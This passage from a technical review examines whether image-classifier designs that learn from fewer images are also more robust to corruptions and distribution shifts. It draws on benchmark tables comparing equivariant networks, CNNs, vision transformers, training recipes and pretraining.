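Those results seem to contain a calculation error, however. They put the invariant network's accuracy at only 38% on brightness, which is a mild corruption for a network that scores 75% on clean images. The figures also change suspiciously smoothly from each corruption to the next in the benchmark's usual order, as they would if each one were the average of all the corruptions up to that point. Undoing such an average gives much more plausible values:

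| Corruption | Published: invariant | Published: equivariant | Recalculated: invariant | Recalculated: equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.9% | 37.5% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| Frosted glass blur | 30.4% | 32.6% | 24.7% | 24.9% |
| Fog | 34.6% | 36.3% | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Brightness | 37.7% | 39.3% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Contrast | 38.3% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 48.1% |
| JPEG compression | 40.8% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
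| All 15 types | 34.3% | 36.6% | 40.8% | 42.4% |

If this reading is right, the equivariant network's average lead is 1.6 points instead of 2.3, and the published mCEs are probably too high as well. The lead is still larger than we would expect from clean accuracy, since the equivariant network was slightly worse on clean images. Most of the lead comes from the three kinds of noise and from contrast, where it is 3 to 4 points each. The two networks differ little on frosted glass, brightness and JPEG compression, and the equivariant network is slightly behind on fog.

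The improvement on noisy images is surprising because neither cropping nor colour change resembles noise. The second penalty might be responsible, since spreading images apart could leave more room for error between classes. The two extra altered copies of each image that the equivariant network processed during training might also have helped. Training a network with only the second penalty and the extra copies would show whether equivariance contributes anything.

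### When the symmetry is wrong

Weiler and Cesa also trained their networks on 12,000 upright digits, where orientation carries information. A six turned upside down looks like a nine, and a four that is mirrored and given a quarter turn can look like a seven. A network that ignores these differences has to confuse some digits:

| Symmetry built in | Error on upright digits |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary CNN) | 0.91% |
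| Sixteen rotations, throughout | 0.95% |
| Sixteen rotations and mirroring, throughout | 1.68% |
| Sixteen rotations, except in the last convolution | 0.75% |
| Sixteen rotations and mirroring, except in the last convolution | 0.68% |

The combination of symmetries that did the most harm when applied throughout the network gave the best result when it was left out of the last convolution. Pen strokes run in every direction even though whole digits don't, so the symmetry helps the early layers but would cause errors in the final classification. Dropping it earlier in the network lost part of this benefit.

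Hue equivariance follows the same pattern on ImageNet. Lengyel and colleagues found that using hue-equivariant layers throughout a ResNet-18 lowered its clean accuracy from 69.7% to 66.9%, while using them in only the first two of its four stages gave 70.0%. On hue-shifted images, the partial version scored 62.3%, the full version 56.9%, and the ordinary network 54.7%. They made the full version narrower to keep the number of weights the same, which may explain part of its drop in clean accuracy.

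The saturation symmetry that nearly halved the error on tissue images increased it on everyday photographs. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the error rose from 32.7% to 41.6% on Caltech-101 and from 32.0% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. A layer that makes a network more robust on tissue images can thus make it less data-efficient on everyday photographs, where the network reaches lower accuracy with the same training images.

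Augmentation carries the same risk. In their 2022 experiments with toy ducks, Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary CNN on rotated copies of its images. When rotation contradicted none of the labels, the augmented CNN nearly matched the rotation-invariant network's accuracy from small training sets, but the rotated copies made the CNN worse when rotation changed the correct answer.

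## Comparisons of many architectures trained on the same data

Some studies compare dozens or thousands of architectures on the same corrupted images, whereas tests of a single change, such as a new filter or a built-in symmetry, cover only a few. In most of these large comparisons, networks with higher clean accuracy also do better on corrupted images, but the training recipe often matters as much as the architecture. Vision transformers are the most disputed case, because they tend to beat CNNs after large-scale pretraining or heavy augmentation but tend to lose to them when both train on ImageNet with only basic augmentation.

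These studies measure robustness well because each one tests all its networks on the same corruptions at the same severities. However, each network trains on only one amount of data, which makes the studies a poor measure of data efficiency. If network B is more accurate than network A after training on the same images, B can probably reach A's accuracy with fewer images, but the comparison doesn't show how many fewer. A might also be more accurate than B when both train on a smaller set, since learning curves often cross.

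### From AlexNet to ResNeXt

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of CNNs trained on clean ImageNet photographs. VGG networks are plain stacks of layers, and ResNets add skip connections. DenseNets pass each layer's output to many later layers, and ResNeXts split each block of layers into parallel branches. For both error measures, lower is better:

| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE | Relative mCE |
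|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.1% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative mCE (the rise in error under corruption) got slightly worse. Based on Hendrycks and Dietterich's published errors, averaged over the 15 corruption types, corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to about 21%, a loss of 35 points, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of 37 points. However, ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so by that measure robustness improved considerably.

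Clean accuracy did not fully determine the ranking. ResNet-18 is 2.6 points less accurate than VGG-19 on clean images but about 3 points more accurate on corrupted ones. This may be partly due to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using their average and spread over a batch of images. ResNets include it, and adding it to VGG-19 lowered the mCE by 7.3 points.

DenseNet-121 also had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite its lower clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute the gains of DenseNets and ResNeXts to how these networks combine features from several layers or branches. Larger size helped too, with ResNeXt-101 having a lower mCE than ResNeXt-50. Two multiscale networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side, had mCEs of about 73 and slightly lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50. One of them, the Multigrid network, was especially good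 on noise, perhaps because its coarse features make it less sensitive to changes in single pixels.

A later test casts doubt on some of these rankings. When Wang and colleagues evaluated published networks for their survey, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 68.0, ResNeXt-50 69.8 and DenseNet-121 72.1. ResNet-50 had moved from last of the three to first, presumably because its training had improved enough to outweigh the other two designs' earlier advantage.

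### Every network in one design family

One way to avoid this problem is to give every network the same training. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) takes this approach with every network in NAS-Bench-201, a family of small CNNs. (NAS stands for neural architecture search, the automated search for good designs.) The networks share an overall layout and differ only in the cell, a small module repeated throughout each network.

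A cell has four nodes, each holding a feature map, and six connections between them. Each connection applies one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, averaging over a 3×3 window, copying the features unchanged, or passing nothing on. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, but many compute the same thing, which leaves 6,466 distinct networks. Each trained for 200 passes through the data with only random flipping and cropping as augmentation. Jung and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, covering all 15 main corruption types at five severities.

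For most corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, the gap between the average network and the best one widened as severity increased. Architecture therefore made a difference even with identical training. The researchers also ranked the networks under each corruption and compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$. If two corruptions put a share $p$ of all pairs of networks in the same order, and there are no ties, then

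$$\tau = 2p - 1$$

A correlation of 0.2, for example, means that two rankings agree on the order of 60% of pairs of networks, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings were mostly uncorrelated, so a network that performs well under one corruption may perform badly under another.

Average corrupted accuracy, however, rose roughly in line with clean accuracy, and networks with more weights generally did better on both. The two results are compatible because averaging over 15 corruption types cancels many of the differences between types, and networks that do badly on everything can produce a clear overall trend even if the better networks have no consistent order.

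Choosing a network from this family by clean accuracy would sacrifice little average robustness. Jung and colleagues ran a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps the improvements. Guided only by clean accuracy, it found networks that averaged 94.65% on clean images and 56.90% on corrupted ones. The best corrupted accuracy in the family was 58.55%, which is 1.65 points higher. Part of that gap is probably luck, because the dataset has only one trained network per architecture and the best of thousands of results tends to be a lucky one. When Mintun and colleagues retrained a single network ten times, its results on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

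Jung and colleagues also took the network with the highest clean accuracy in the family and changed one of its six operations at a time. Every change lowered its accuracy on both corrupted and clean images, though the drop on clean images was inevitable because no other network in the family does better on them. Some of the changes made the network harder to attack adversarially while lowering its clean accuracy only slightly.

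The network most accurate on corrupted images differs from the one most accurate on clean images by two operations. It drops a 3×3 convolution from one connection and replaces a 1×1 convolution with a 3×3 one on another. This fits a pattern among the 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 ones. The 20 most robust mostly place the two convolutions one after the other and almost never put one on the direct connection from the cell's input to its output. All 408 have the same number of weights, so size can't explain the pattern.

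Researchers could test the link with data efficiency directly by retraining the family on 1,000 and 10,000 images and checking whether, among networks with equal clean accuracy, those that needed fewer images are also more accurate under corruption. The networks are small, but training thousands of them at each training-set size would still take a lot of compute, so a random sample of a few hundred might be a sensible start.

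### Vision transformers with published weights

In many comparisons, vision transformers have done better than CNNs on corrupted images, even though they have weaker priors and need more training data. If a strong prior made networks more robust, they should have done worse.

*Exploring Corruption Robustness* compared 14 vision transformers, four CNNs and two MLP-Mixers, all with published weights. An MLP-Mixer also divides the image into patches, but replaces attention with two kinds of small fully connected network, one that combines information across patches and one that works within each patch. The paper's corruption score is the average error at severities 2 and 5, without division by AlexNet's error, so it is not comparable with a standard mCE:

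| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 76.0% | 65.5% |
| MLP-Mixer, base | 60 million | 72.5% | 65.5% |
| ViT, base | 86 million | 75.7% | 58.6% |
| DeiT, tiny | 5 million | 71.9% | 60.1% |
| DeiT, small | 22 million | 79.7% | 47.8% |
| Swin, tiny | 28 million | 80.9% | 50.7% |

ViT is the original vision transformer, DeiT is a version with a training method designed for smaller datasets, and Swin restricts attention to local windows. The base ViT has almost the same clean accuracy as ResNet-50, but its error on corrupted images is 7 points lower. The tiny DeiT has a fifth as many weights as ResNet-50 and is less accurate on clean images, but it is also more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted ones.

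The paper also reports that networks with a stronger preference for shape over texture were generally more robust. The tiny Swin is an exception: it relies on shape slightly less than ResNet-50 does, but its error is 15 points lower. This fits the earlier evidence that shape preference is mostly a by-product of whatever makes a network robust.

In Wang and colleagues' survey, transformers again had the lowest mCEs among networks trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. The best was MViTv2-L at 41.9, while the best CNN, ResNeXt-101, had 52.9. But MViTv2-L also had higher clean accuracy, 85.1% against 82.2%. The next table pairs CNNs and transformers from the survey whose clean accuracies are within a point of each other. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes:

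| Training data | CNN | Clean | mCE | Transformer | Clean | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 68.0 | EdgeNeXt-S | 80.0% | 61.2 |
| ImageNet | ResNeXt-101 | 82.2% | 52.9 | EdgeNeXt-B | 83.0% | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | BiT-152 | 78.3% | 58.9 | ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 61.8 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 47.1 | Swin-B | 84.7% | 44.7 |
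| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 47.1 | Swin-L | 85.8% | 41.7 |

The transformer is clearly ahead in two of the five pairs and ahead by less in a third. The CNN is ahead in the other two, but only barely in one. EdgeNeXt, which the survey counts as a transformer, also contains convolutions, and BiT-152 is about ten times as large as ViT-B/16. The two pairs that compare ConvNeXt with Swin are the fairest, because the models have nearly the same number of weights and were trained on the same images. In both pairs, Swin is slightly less accurate on clean images but more robust.

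Even the ConvNeXt and Swin results don't show that a weaker prior makes a network more robust. Swin's local windows give it some of the locality of a CNN, so it is not a purely data-hungry design. The networks may also have been trained with different augmentation. According to the survey, studies of attention disagree. One found transformers about as robust as ResNets, and another found them more robust than BiT. A third made CNNs more robust by having them divide the image into patches, so part of the transformers' advantage may come from the patches instead of attention.

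### The same comparison with aligned training

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair because transformers had usually been trained with strong augmentation that the CNNs lacked. They trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for up to 100 passes with the same basic augmentation (cropping, flipping and small colour changes). However, they trained the CNNs with SGD, the standard optimiser, and used AdamW for the transformers and MLP-Mixers because SGD can fail to train those models.

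With this aligned training, CNNs did best on common corruptions, followed by transformers and then MLP-Mixers of comparable size. The top five networks on ImageNet-C were all CNNs, led by ResNeXt-101. Swin behaved more like a CNN than other transformers did, and Tang and colleagues suggest its local windows may be the reason.

They also trained some networks in other ways. The "transformer recipe" in the table comes from DeiT and includes stronger augmentation, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. In "half adversarial" training, half of the images in each batch have been altered by an attack:

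| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Aligned | 76.3% | 41.4 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | Aligned | 69.2% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Aligned | 66.7% | 30.0 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Aligned | 62.6% | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Aligned, half adversarial | 70.0% | 42.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer recipe | 75.1% | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer recipe, half adversarial | 74.7% | 48.5 |

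Tang and colleagues define the ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, but the ResNet-50 score of 41.4 is probably ordinary accuracy in per cent. Under their definition, it would mean an mCE of 58.6, far better than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich found for a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy. The score is much closer to the average corrupted accuracy of their ResNet-50, which is about 39%.

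In the first four rows, most of the CNNs' advantage on corrupted images comes from their higher accuracy on clean ones. With aligned training, ViT-B/16 scores 11 points lower than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but it is also 10 points less accurate on clean ones. MobileNetV3, a CNN with slightly higher clean accuracy than the transformer, has almost the same corrupted score. With the transformer recipe, ViT-B/16 nearly matches ResNet-50 on clean images and equals it on corrupted ones. With aligned training, the transformer therefore learned less from the same photographs, but it was not unusually fragile for its clean accuracy.

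Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised ViT-B/16's score from 29.9 to 50.2, but raised ResNet-50's only from 41.4 to 42.7. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's features during training to prevent overfitting, raised the transformer's score to 40.5 without extra images, but had inconsistent effects on CNNs. Both results suggest that ImageNet alone gave the transformer too little data.

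The two findings about transformers can therefore both be true. ImageNet's 1.28 million images are not enough on their own for a transformer to learn the layout of images well, whereas a CNN has part of that knowledge built in. More images or stronger augmentation can make up for the missing prior, and the transformer then matches or outperforms the CNN.

For someone with a fixed set of images and little augmentation, the aligned comparison suggests that the more data-efficient design will also classify corrupted photographs better, mainly because it classifies all photographs better. Someone choosing among published networks may reasonably prefer a transformer, but its robustness depends on pretraining and augmentation as well as architecture. Neither comparison shows that data efficiency causes robustness. The aligned results also come from training on more than a million images, so they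 don't show how large the gap would be with a few thousand.

### The training recipe as a rival cause

Changing how ResNet-50 trains can alter its robustness more than replacing it with another architecture. The first five rows below come from *Suppress and Diversify*, and the last two from results that Wang and colleagues collected:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
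| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6% | 75.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 |
| AugMix and stylised images | 74.8% | 64.9 |
| PRIME | 77.0% | 57.5 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each image, and label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less certain of each label. PRIME applies random transformations chosen to be as varied as possible. It lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) by 19 points with only a small gain in clean accuracy. As with any augmentation, part of PRIME's gain could come from transformations that resemble the test corruptions. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, replacing ResNet-50 with the much larger ResNeXt-101 lowered mCE by 14.5 points and raised clean accuracy by about 3 points.

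Including corrupted images in the training set has an even larger effect on robustness to that type of corruption. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, replacing between 0% and 100% of them with noisy or blurred versions, and repeated each experiment ten times.

A network trained only on clean images had an accuracy of about 25% on test images with a fifth of their pixels turned black or white (salt-and-pepper noise). When 10% to 20% of the training images were corrupted in the same way, accuracy on the noisy images rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. For the strongest blur, blurring a similar share of the training images raised accuracy from about 20% to over 80%.

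The paper recommends corrupting 10% of the training images, because corrupting more brought little further benefit. But it tested each network only on the corruption used in its training, so the results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise made a network much worse on fog. The method suits a user who knows how the camera will corrupt the images. For that user, 4,500 noisy images may help more than any of the architectural changes described so far.

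Strong augmentation might also remove architectural advantages. The evidence is mixed, and the effect seems to depend on why one architecture was better. In Tang and colleagues' tests, AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3 and the MLP-Mixer's from 26.6 to 40.3, shrinking the gap between them from about 15 points to 4. The MLP-Mixer has few built-in assumptions about images, and augmentation appears to supply some of what it lacks. This agrees with Mei and colleagues' theory, in which augmentation and a built-in symmetry can be interchangeable.

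*Suppress and Diversify* found the opposite for two CNNs. With standard training, the small network MobileNetV2 had an mCE of 86.2, 9.5 points worse than ResNet-50. Modern training recipes barely changed MobileNetV2's mCE but lowered ResNet-50's to 66.5, so the gap grew to almost 20 points. Both networks have the convolutional prior, and ResNet-50's main advantage is its size. A larger network can probably learn more from varied training images, while a small one may lack the capacity to do so. Vasconcelos and colleagues' anti-aliasing filters also still helped when combined with RandAugment.

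A claim that an architecture is more robust is therefore much stronger if the advantage holds under both basic and heavy augmentation, but few of the comparisons report both. Using one recipe for every network only partly solves the problem, because the recipe may suit some designs better than others. When Tang and colleagues switched MobileNetV3 from SGD to AdamW, its clean accuracy rose from 69.2% to 73.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5, but the same switch generally made ResNets less robust. Tuning each network separately on clean validation images, as Brigato and colleagues did for small datasets, would be fairer.

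### Simplicity bias and unstable features

Researchers have recently looked for properties inside a network that might explain why some designs are more robust. One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. A network with this bias should respond mainly to gradual changes across an image, which noise disturbs less than fine detail.

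Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested the idea on CLIP networks, which learn from images paired with text. They replaced the ReLU step in two ResNets with a smoother function and then trained the networks further on CIFAR-10. The function is

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta x}{1-\beta}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)\ln\!\left(1+e^{x/(1-\beta)}\right)$$

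where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, $f$ becomes the ordinary ReLU, with its sharp corner at zero. At $\beta = 0.8$ it bends gradually and has a value of 0.07 at zero.

To measure simplicity bias, Chang and colleagues blended two images at only some frequencies and recorded how much the network's output changed. They then divided the sensitivity to low frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones. For the ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.6 with ReLU to 2.4 at $\beta = 0.7$, so the smoother function did shift the network towards low frequencies. Its accuracy on clean and corrupted images changed as follows:

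| $\beta$ | Clean | Nine corruptions | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 96.0% | 79.7% | 55.9% | 38.6% | 88.9% |
| 0.9 | 96.2% | 79.5% | 54.5% | 35.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 81.3% | 63.3% | 38.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 96.7% | 78.6% | 55.4% | 26.2% | 91.4% |

Moderate smoothing improves both clean and corrupted accuracy. With more smoothing, clean accuracy continues to rise, but corrupted accuracy drops below that of the original network. Choosing $\beta$ by clean accuracy would therefore select the least robust of the four versions.

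The averages depend heavily on two kinds of noise. Impulse noise accounts for about half of the gain at $\beta = 0.8$, and without shot noise the version with $\beta = 0.7$ would average slightly higher than the original. Accuracy on shot noise rises and falls irregularly as $\beta$ changes, which suggests that chance plays a part. The loss on shot noise is surprising, since a network that relies less on high frequencies should cope better with noise.

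Simplicity bias also fails to predict which of the two ResNets is more robust. The original ResNet-101 had a ratio of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for ResNet-50, but it scored 84.2% on the corrupted images, 4.5 points more than ResNet-50. Their clean accuracy differed by less than a point. A preference for low frequencies may help within one design, but this ratio predicts robustness poorly across designs.

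*Suppress and Diversify* instead examines which features in a ResNet-18 remain stable under corruption, measuring how much each feature changes relative to the change in the image. Early layers had many stable features, and later layers had far fewer. The researchers then kept either the more stable or the less stable half of the features in the network's first stage, set the rest to zero, and trained a new final layer on clean images. The version that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy under corruption.

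Their method uses this finding during training. Between passes through the data, it identifies the filters whose outputs change least when the images are altered, and replaces the less stable ones with flipped or rearranged copies of the stable ones, leaving the architecture unchanged. For ResNet-50, this lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 with standard training and from 66.5 to 61.5 with the modern recipe, but clean accuracy from the same data fell by 1.2 points in both cases. VGG-19 improved on both measures, with clean accuracy rising from 73.9% to 75.9% and the mCE falling from 81.6 to 79.7.

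## Studies that vary the amount of training data

Measuring data efficiency properly requires training each network on several amounts of data. Liu and colleagues did this with language models and found that changes that improve data efficiency also improve robustness in some tasks but not in others. Most of the image studies test natural shifts, in which the test images come from a different source, such as sketches or another hospital, and have no added noise or blur. In these studies, more training images generally make a classifier more robust, but the source of the images can matter as much as their number.

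### Eight tests with language models

Liu and colleagues used three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), judging whether a review is positive (sentiment), and finding the answer to a question in a passage (question answering). They took models already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on labelled samples of many sizes from each task.

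Studies that vary the amount of training data compare models at equal accuracy on familiar text, which usually requires interpolation. Suppose model A needs 4,000 examples to reach 80% on familiar text, and then scores 70% on unfamiliar text. Model B scores 78% on familiar text and 69% on unfamiliar text after 1,000 examples, and 82% and 73% after 2,000. By interpolation, B would score 80% and 71% after about 1,500 examples, so B is more data-efficient and one point more robust.

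Liu and colleagues also retuned the training settings for every sample size, so their baselines are less open to the objection Brigato and colleagues raised about research on small image datasets.

They tested three changes. The first, prompting, words the task as ordinary language, so that the model can draw on what it has already learned. The second was model size, with five versions of the language model BERT that ranged from 2 layers to 24. The third was the amount of text in pretraining (the first stage of learning), which ranged from 10 million to a billion tokens, or word pieces. Every change improved data efficiency in every task where the researchers tried it, but the effect on average robustness varied:

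| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Better, with few examples | Better, with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | Little change |

Robustness improved in five of the eight cases. The benefits of prompting disappeared at about 1,000 examples for inference and 130 for sentiment, and the Feature Refiner's gain in clean accuracy similarly shrank as the number of labels grew.

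Results also differed between test sets in ways the averages don't show. Prompting did not improve robustness when the model was trained on one inference dataset, MultiNLI, and tested on another, SNLI. More pretraining text helped with biomedical questions, although it did not change the average for question answering.

Larger models trained on single sentences were less robust on whole paragraphs, but only because their accuracy on sentences rose while their accuracy on paragraphs stayed about the same.

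Training on fewer examples might make a model more robust because it learns fewer accidental patterns. In SNLI, for instance, the word "cat" happens to be a sign that two sentences contradict each other, and a model whose training examples don't include the word can't learn this. If this were the main cause of robustness, models given no task examples should be the most robust. But they were no more robust than the trend among prompted models given some examples would predict, and sometimes less.

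The method can be used directly on images, because it needs only clean and corrupted accuracy at several training-set sizes. The results are harder to apply to images, because all the language models were pretrained and the changes they were tested on, such as topic or length, have no close equivalent among noise, blur and compression. The results are enough to reject the claim that anything that reduces the data a model needs also makes it more robust, but they don't show how often the two improvements occur together in image classifiers.

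### A CNN and a transformer on the same data budgets

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer from scratch on 120,000 to 2.4 million images. The transformer has about 88% as many weights as the CNN. They tested both on 100 ImageNet classes, using clean images and four natural shifts: ImageNetV2, sketches, artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures, and photographs chosen because an earlier ResNet-50 had misclassified them. "Shifted" in the table means average accuracy on those four sets:

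| Training images | ResNet-50: clean | ResNet-50: shifted | Transformer: clean | Transformer: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 from ImageNet | 87.0% | 42.4% | 71.3% | 25.6% |
| Twice as many, with OpenImages | 90.4% | 51.1% | 78.5% | 32.5% |
| 4 times, with LAION | 90.1% | 57.0% | 78.7% | 37.6% |
| 10 times, mixed sources | 90.8% | 65.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |
| 20 times, mixed sources | 92.7% | 70.2% | 87.8% | 57.6% |
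| 10 times, ImageNet only | 95.6% | 50.5% | 94.2% | 47.4% |

The CNN does better on both measures in every row, so it is the better choice for anyone with a fixed set of images and no pretraining. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' aligned comparison on common corruptions. The fourth shift should, if anything, put the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, since it consists of images that the same architecture failed on.

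The order reverses when the models are compared at equal clean accuracy. The CNN reaches 87% with 120,000 images, and the transformer needs nearly 20 times as many to match it. At that clean accuracy, the transformer's shifted accuracy is 57.6%, about 15 points higher than the CNN's. By Liu and colleagues' definitions, the CNN is much more data-efficient and the transformer is more robust.

However, the extra images probably explain most of this reversal. OpenImages, LAION and the other added collections contain pictures from a wider range of sources than ImageNet. As Feuer and colleagues added them, the CNN's clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 91% while its shifted accuracy rose from 51.1% to 65.5%. The same effect appears in the two rows with ten times the data, which have equal numbers of images. The CNN scores 15 points higher on shifted images when trained on the mixed sources than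 on ImageNet alone, although ImageNet alone gives higher clean accuracy.

A matched comparison therefore has to draw every sample from one source. The ImageNet-only row comes closest, since both networks were trained on the same photographs and their clean accuracies differ by only 1.4 points. In that row, the CNN leads by 3.1 points on shifted images, so its data efficiency does not seem to have reduced its robustness.

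Feuer and colleagues also trained two newer transformers on the 120,000 images. One of them, GC-ViT, which changes the attention mechanism, reached 80.3% on clean images and 39.5% on shifted ones. The plain transformer did slightly worse on both with four times as much data. By interpolation, a plain transformer with GC-ViT's clean accuracy would score about 41% or 42% on shifted images, after training on more varied images. The new design thus improved both clean and shifted accuracy, but its shifted accuracy is roughly what one would expect from its clean accuracy. Nearly half of its gain on the shifted sets came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 12.4% to 37.8%.

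These experiments don't cover common corruptions, and even the smallest training set is far too large to count as low-data. The training augmentation also included random blur and colour changes. Every network was trained for 256 passes through its data, so networks trained on more images also received more weight updates.

### Model size and image resolution

Feuer and colleagues trained ResNets of three sizes and found that larger ones were more robust to natural shifts when trained on plenty of data. But with 120,000 images or fewer, extra weights could make a network less robust.

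Their survey of 650 published networks gives a different impression, because most of those networks learned from at least a million images. They counted how many networks of each kind were among the 100 most robust:

| Kind of network | Number surveyed | In the top 100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million weights | 438 | 13 | 3% |
| 50 to 100 million weights | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| Over 100 million weights | 86 | 54 | 63% |
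| Convolutional | 385 | 40 | 10% |
| Vision transformer | 204 | 60 | 29% |

Transformers do better than CNNs here, although the plain transformer did worse than the ResNet-50 in every controlled test without pretraining. Feuer and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to newer designs and better pretraining. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of 326 models, notes that more of the newer transformers were trained on ImageNet-21k, while most CNNs were trained on the smaller ImageNet, so an apparent effect of architecture may be due to the training data.

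Size and resolution are also hard to separate from other changes. A larger network may be deeper and wider, and usually needs more computation for each image. Higher resolution adds both detail and computation. In the survey, networks with higher-resolution input tended to be more robust to natural shifts, though resolution mattered less than architecture or size.

Resolution seems to matter less for common corruptions. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2021) tested trained networks and changed only the resolution of the test images. Choosing the best resolution usually raised accuracy significantly on two natural shifts. On the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C, the best resolution was often the one used in training. ImageNet-C images are only 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them adds no information.

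### Pretraining adds uncounted data

Many low-data studies start with a network that has already been trained on a large set of images. For example, a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 1,370 labelled photographs of wild animals has learned from about 900 times that many images. Pretraining can improve both data efficiency and robustness, so we can learn little about architecture by comparing two networks with different pretraining.

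In one experiment, Feuer and colleagues kept the number of pretraining images constant and varied their content. They then trained each network on the 100-class task:

| Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 27.9% |
| 100 classes, mixed sources | 69.8% | 29.0% |
| Computer-generated fractals | 72.9% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet without the 100 test classes | 74.1% | 33.1% |
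| All of ImageNet | 77.1% | 35.8% |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised clean and shifted accuracy by almost eight points each. Pretraining on fractals, which involves no photographs, raised both by more than three points. The ImageNet gain is useful but may not be additional robustness, because doubling the plain transformer's training set from 120,000 images also raised its clean and shifted accuracy by about seven points each.

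Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, varied the number of labels after pretraining. They used three datasets, each at three small sizes between 1,000 and about 30,000 images:

- Everyday objects from ImageNet, with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. The shifted tests include sketches, renditions and unusual viewpoints.
- Animals photographed by automatic cameras. The shifted test uses cameras in other places.
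- Tissue slides that may contain a tumour. The shifted test uses slides from another hospital.

The next table gives averages over the three sizes. All the networks are the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and differ only in pretraining. For each one, the researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a classifier on top:

| Pretraining | Objects: clean | Objects: shifted | Animals: clean | Animals: shifted | Tissue: clean | Tissue: shifted |
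|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN (ImageNet, no labels) | 61.4% | 22.8% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| DINO (ImageNet, no labels) | 56.7% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet with labels | – | – | 22.3% | 18.6% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| ImageNet-21k with labels | – | – | 16.8% | 16.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| CLIP (400 million images with text) | 50.8% | 27.5% | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |

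Since every network had the same number of labels, higher clean accuracy means better data efficiency at these sizes, but it does not reliably mean higher accuracy on shifted images. CLIP is the least accurate on clean objects and the most accurate on shifted ones. On tissue, MSN is three points better than labelled ImageNet pretraining on familiar slides but more than four points worse at the new hospital. The architecture is identical throughout, so it can't explain these reversals.

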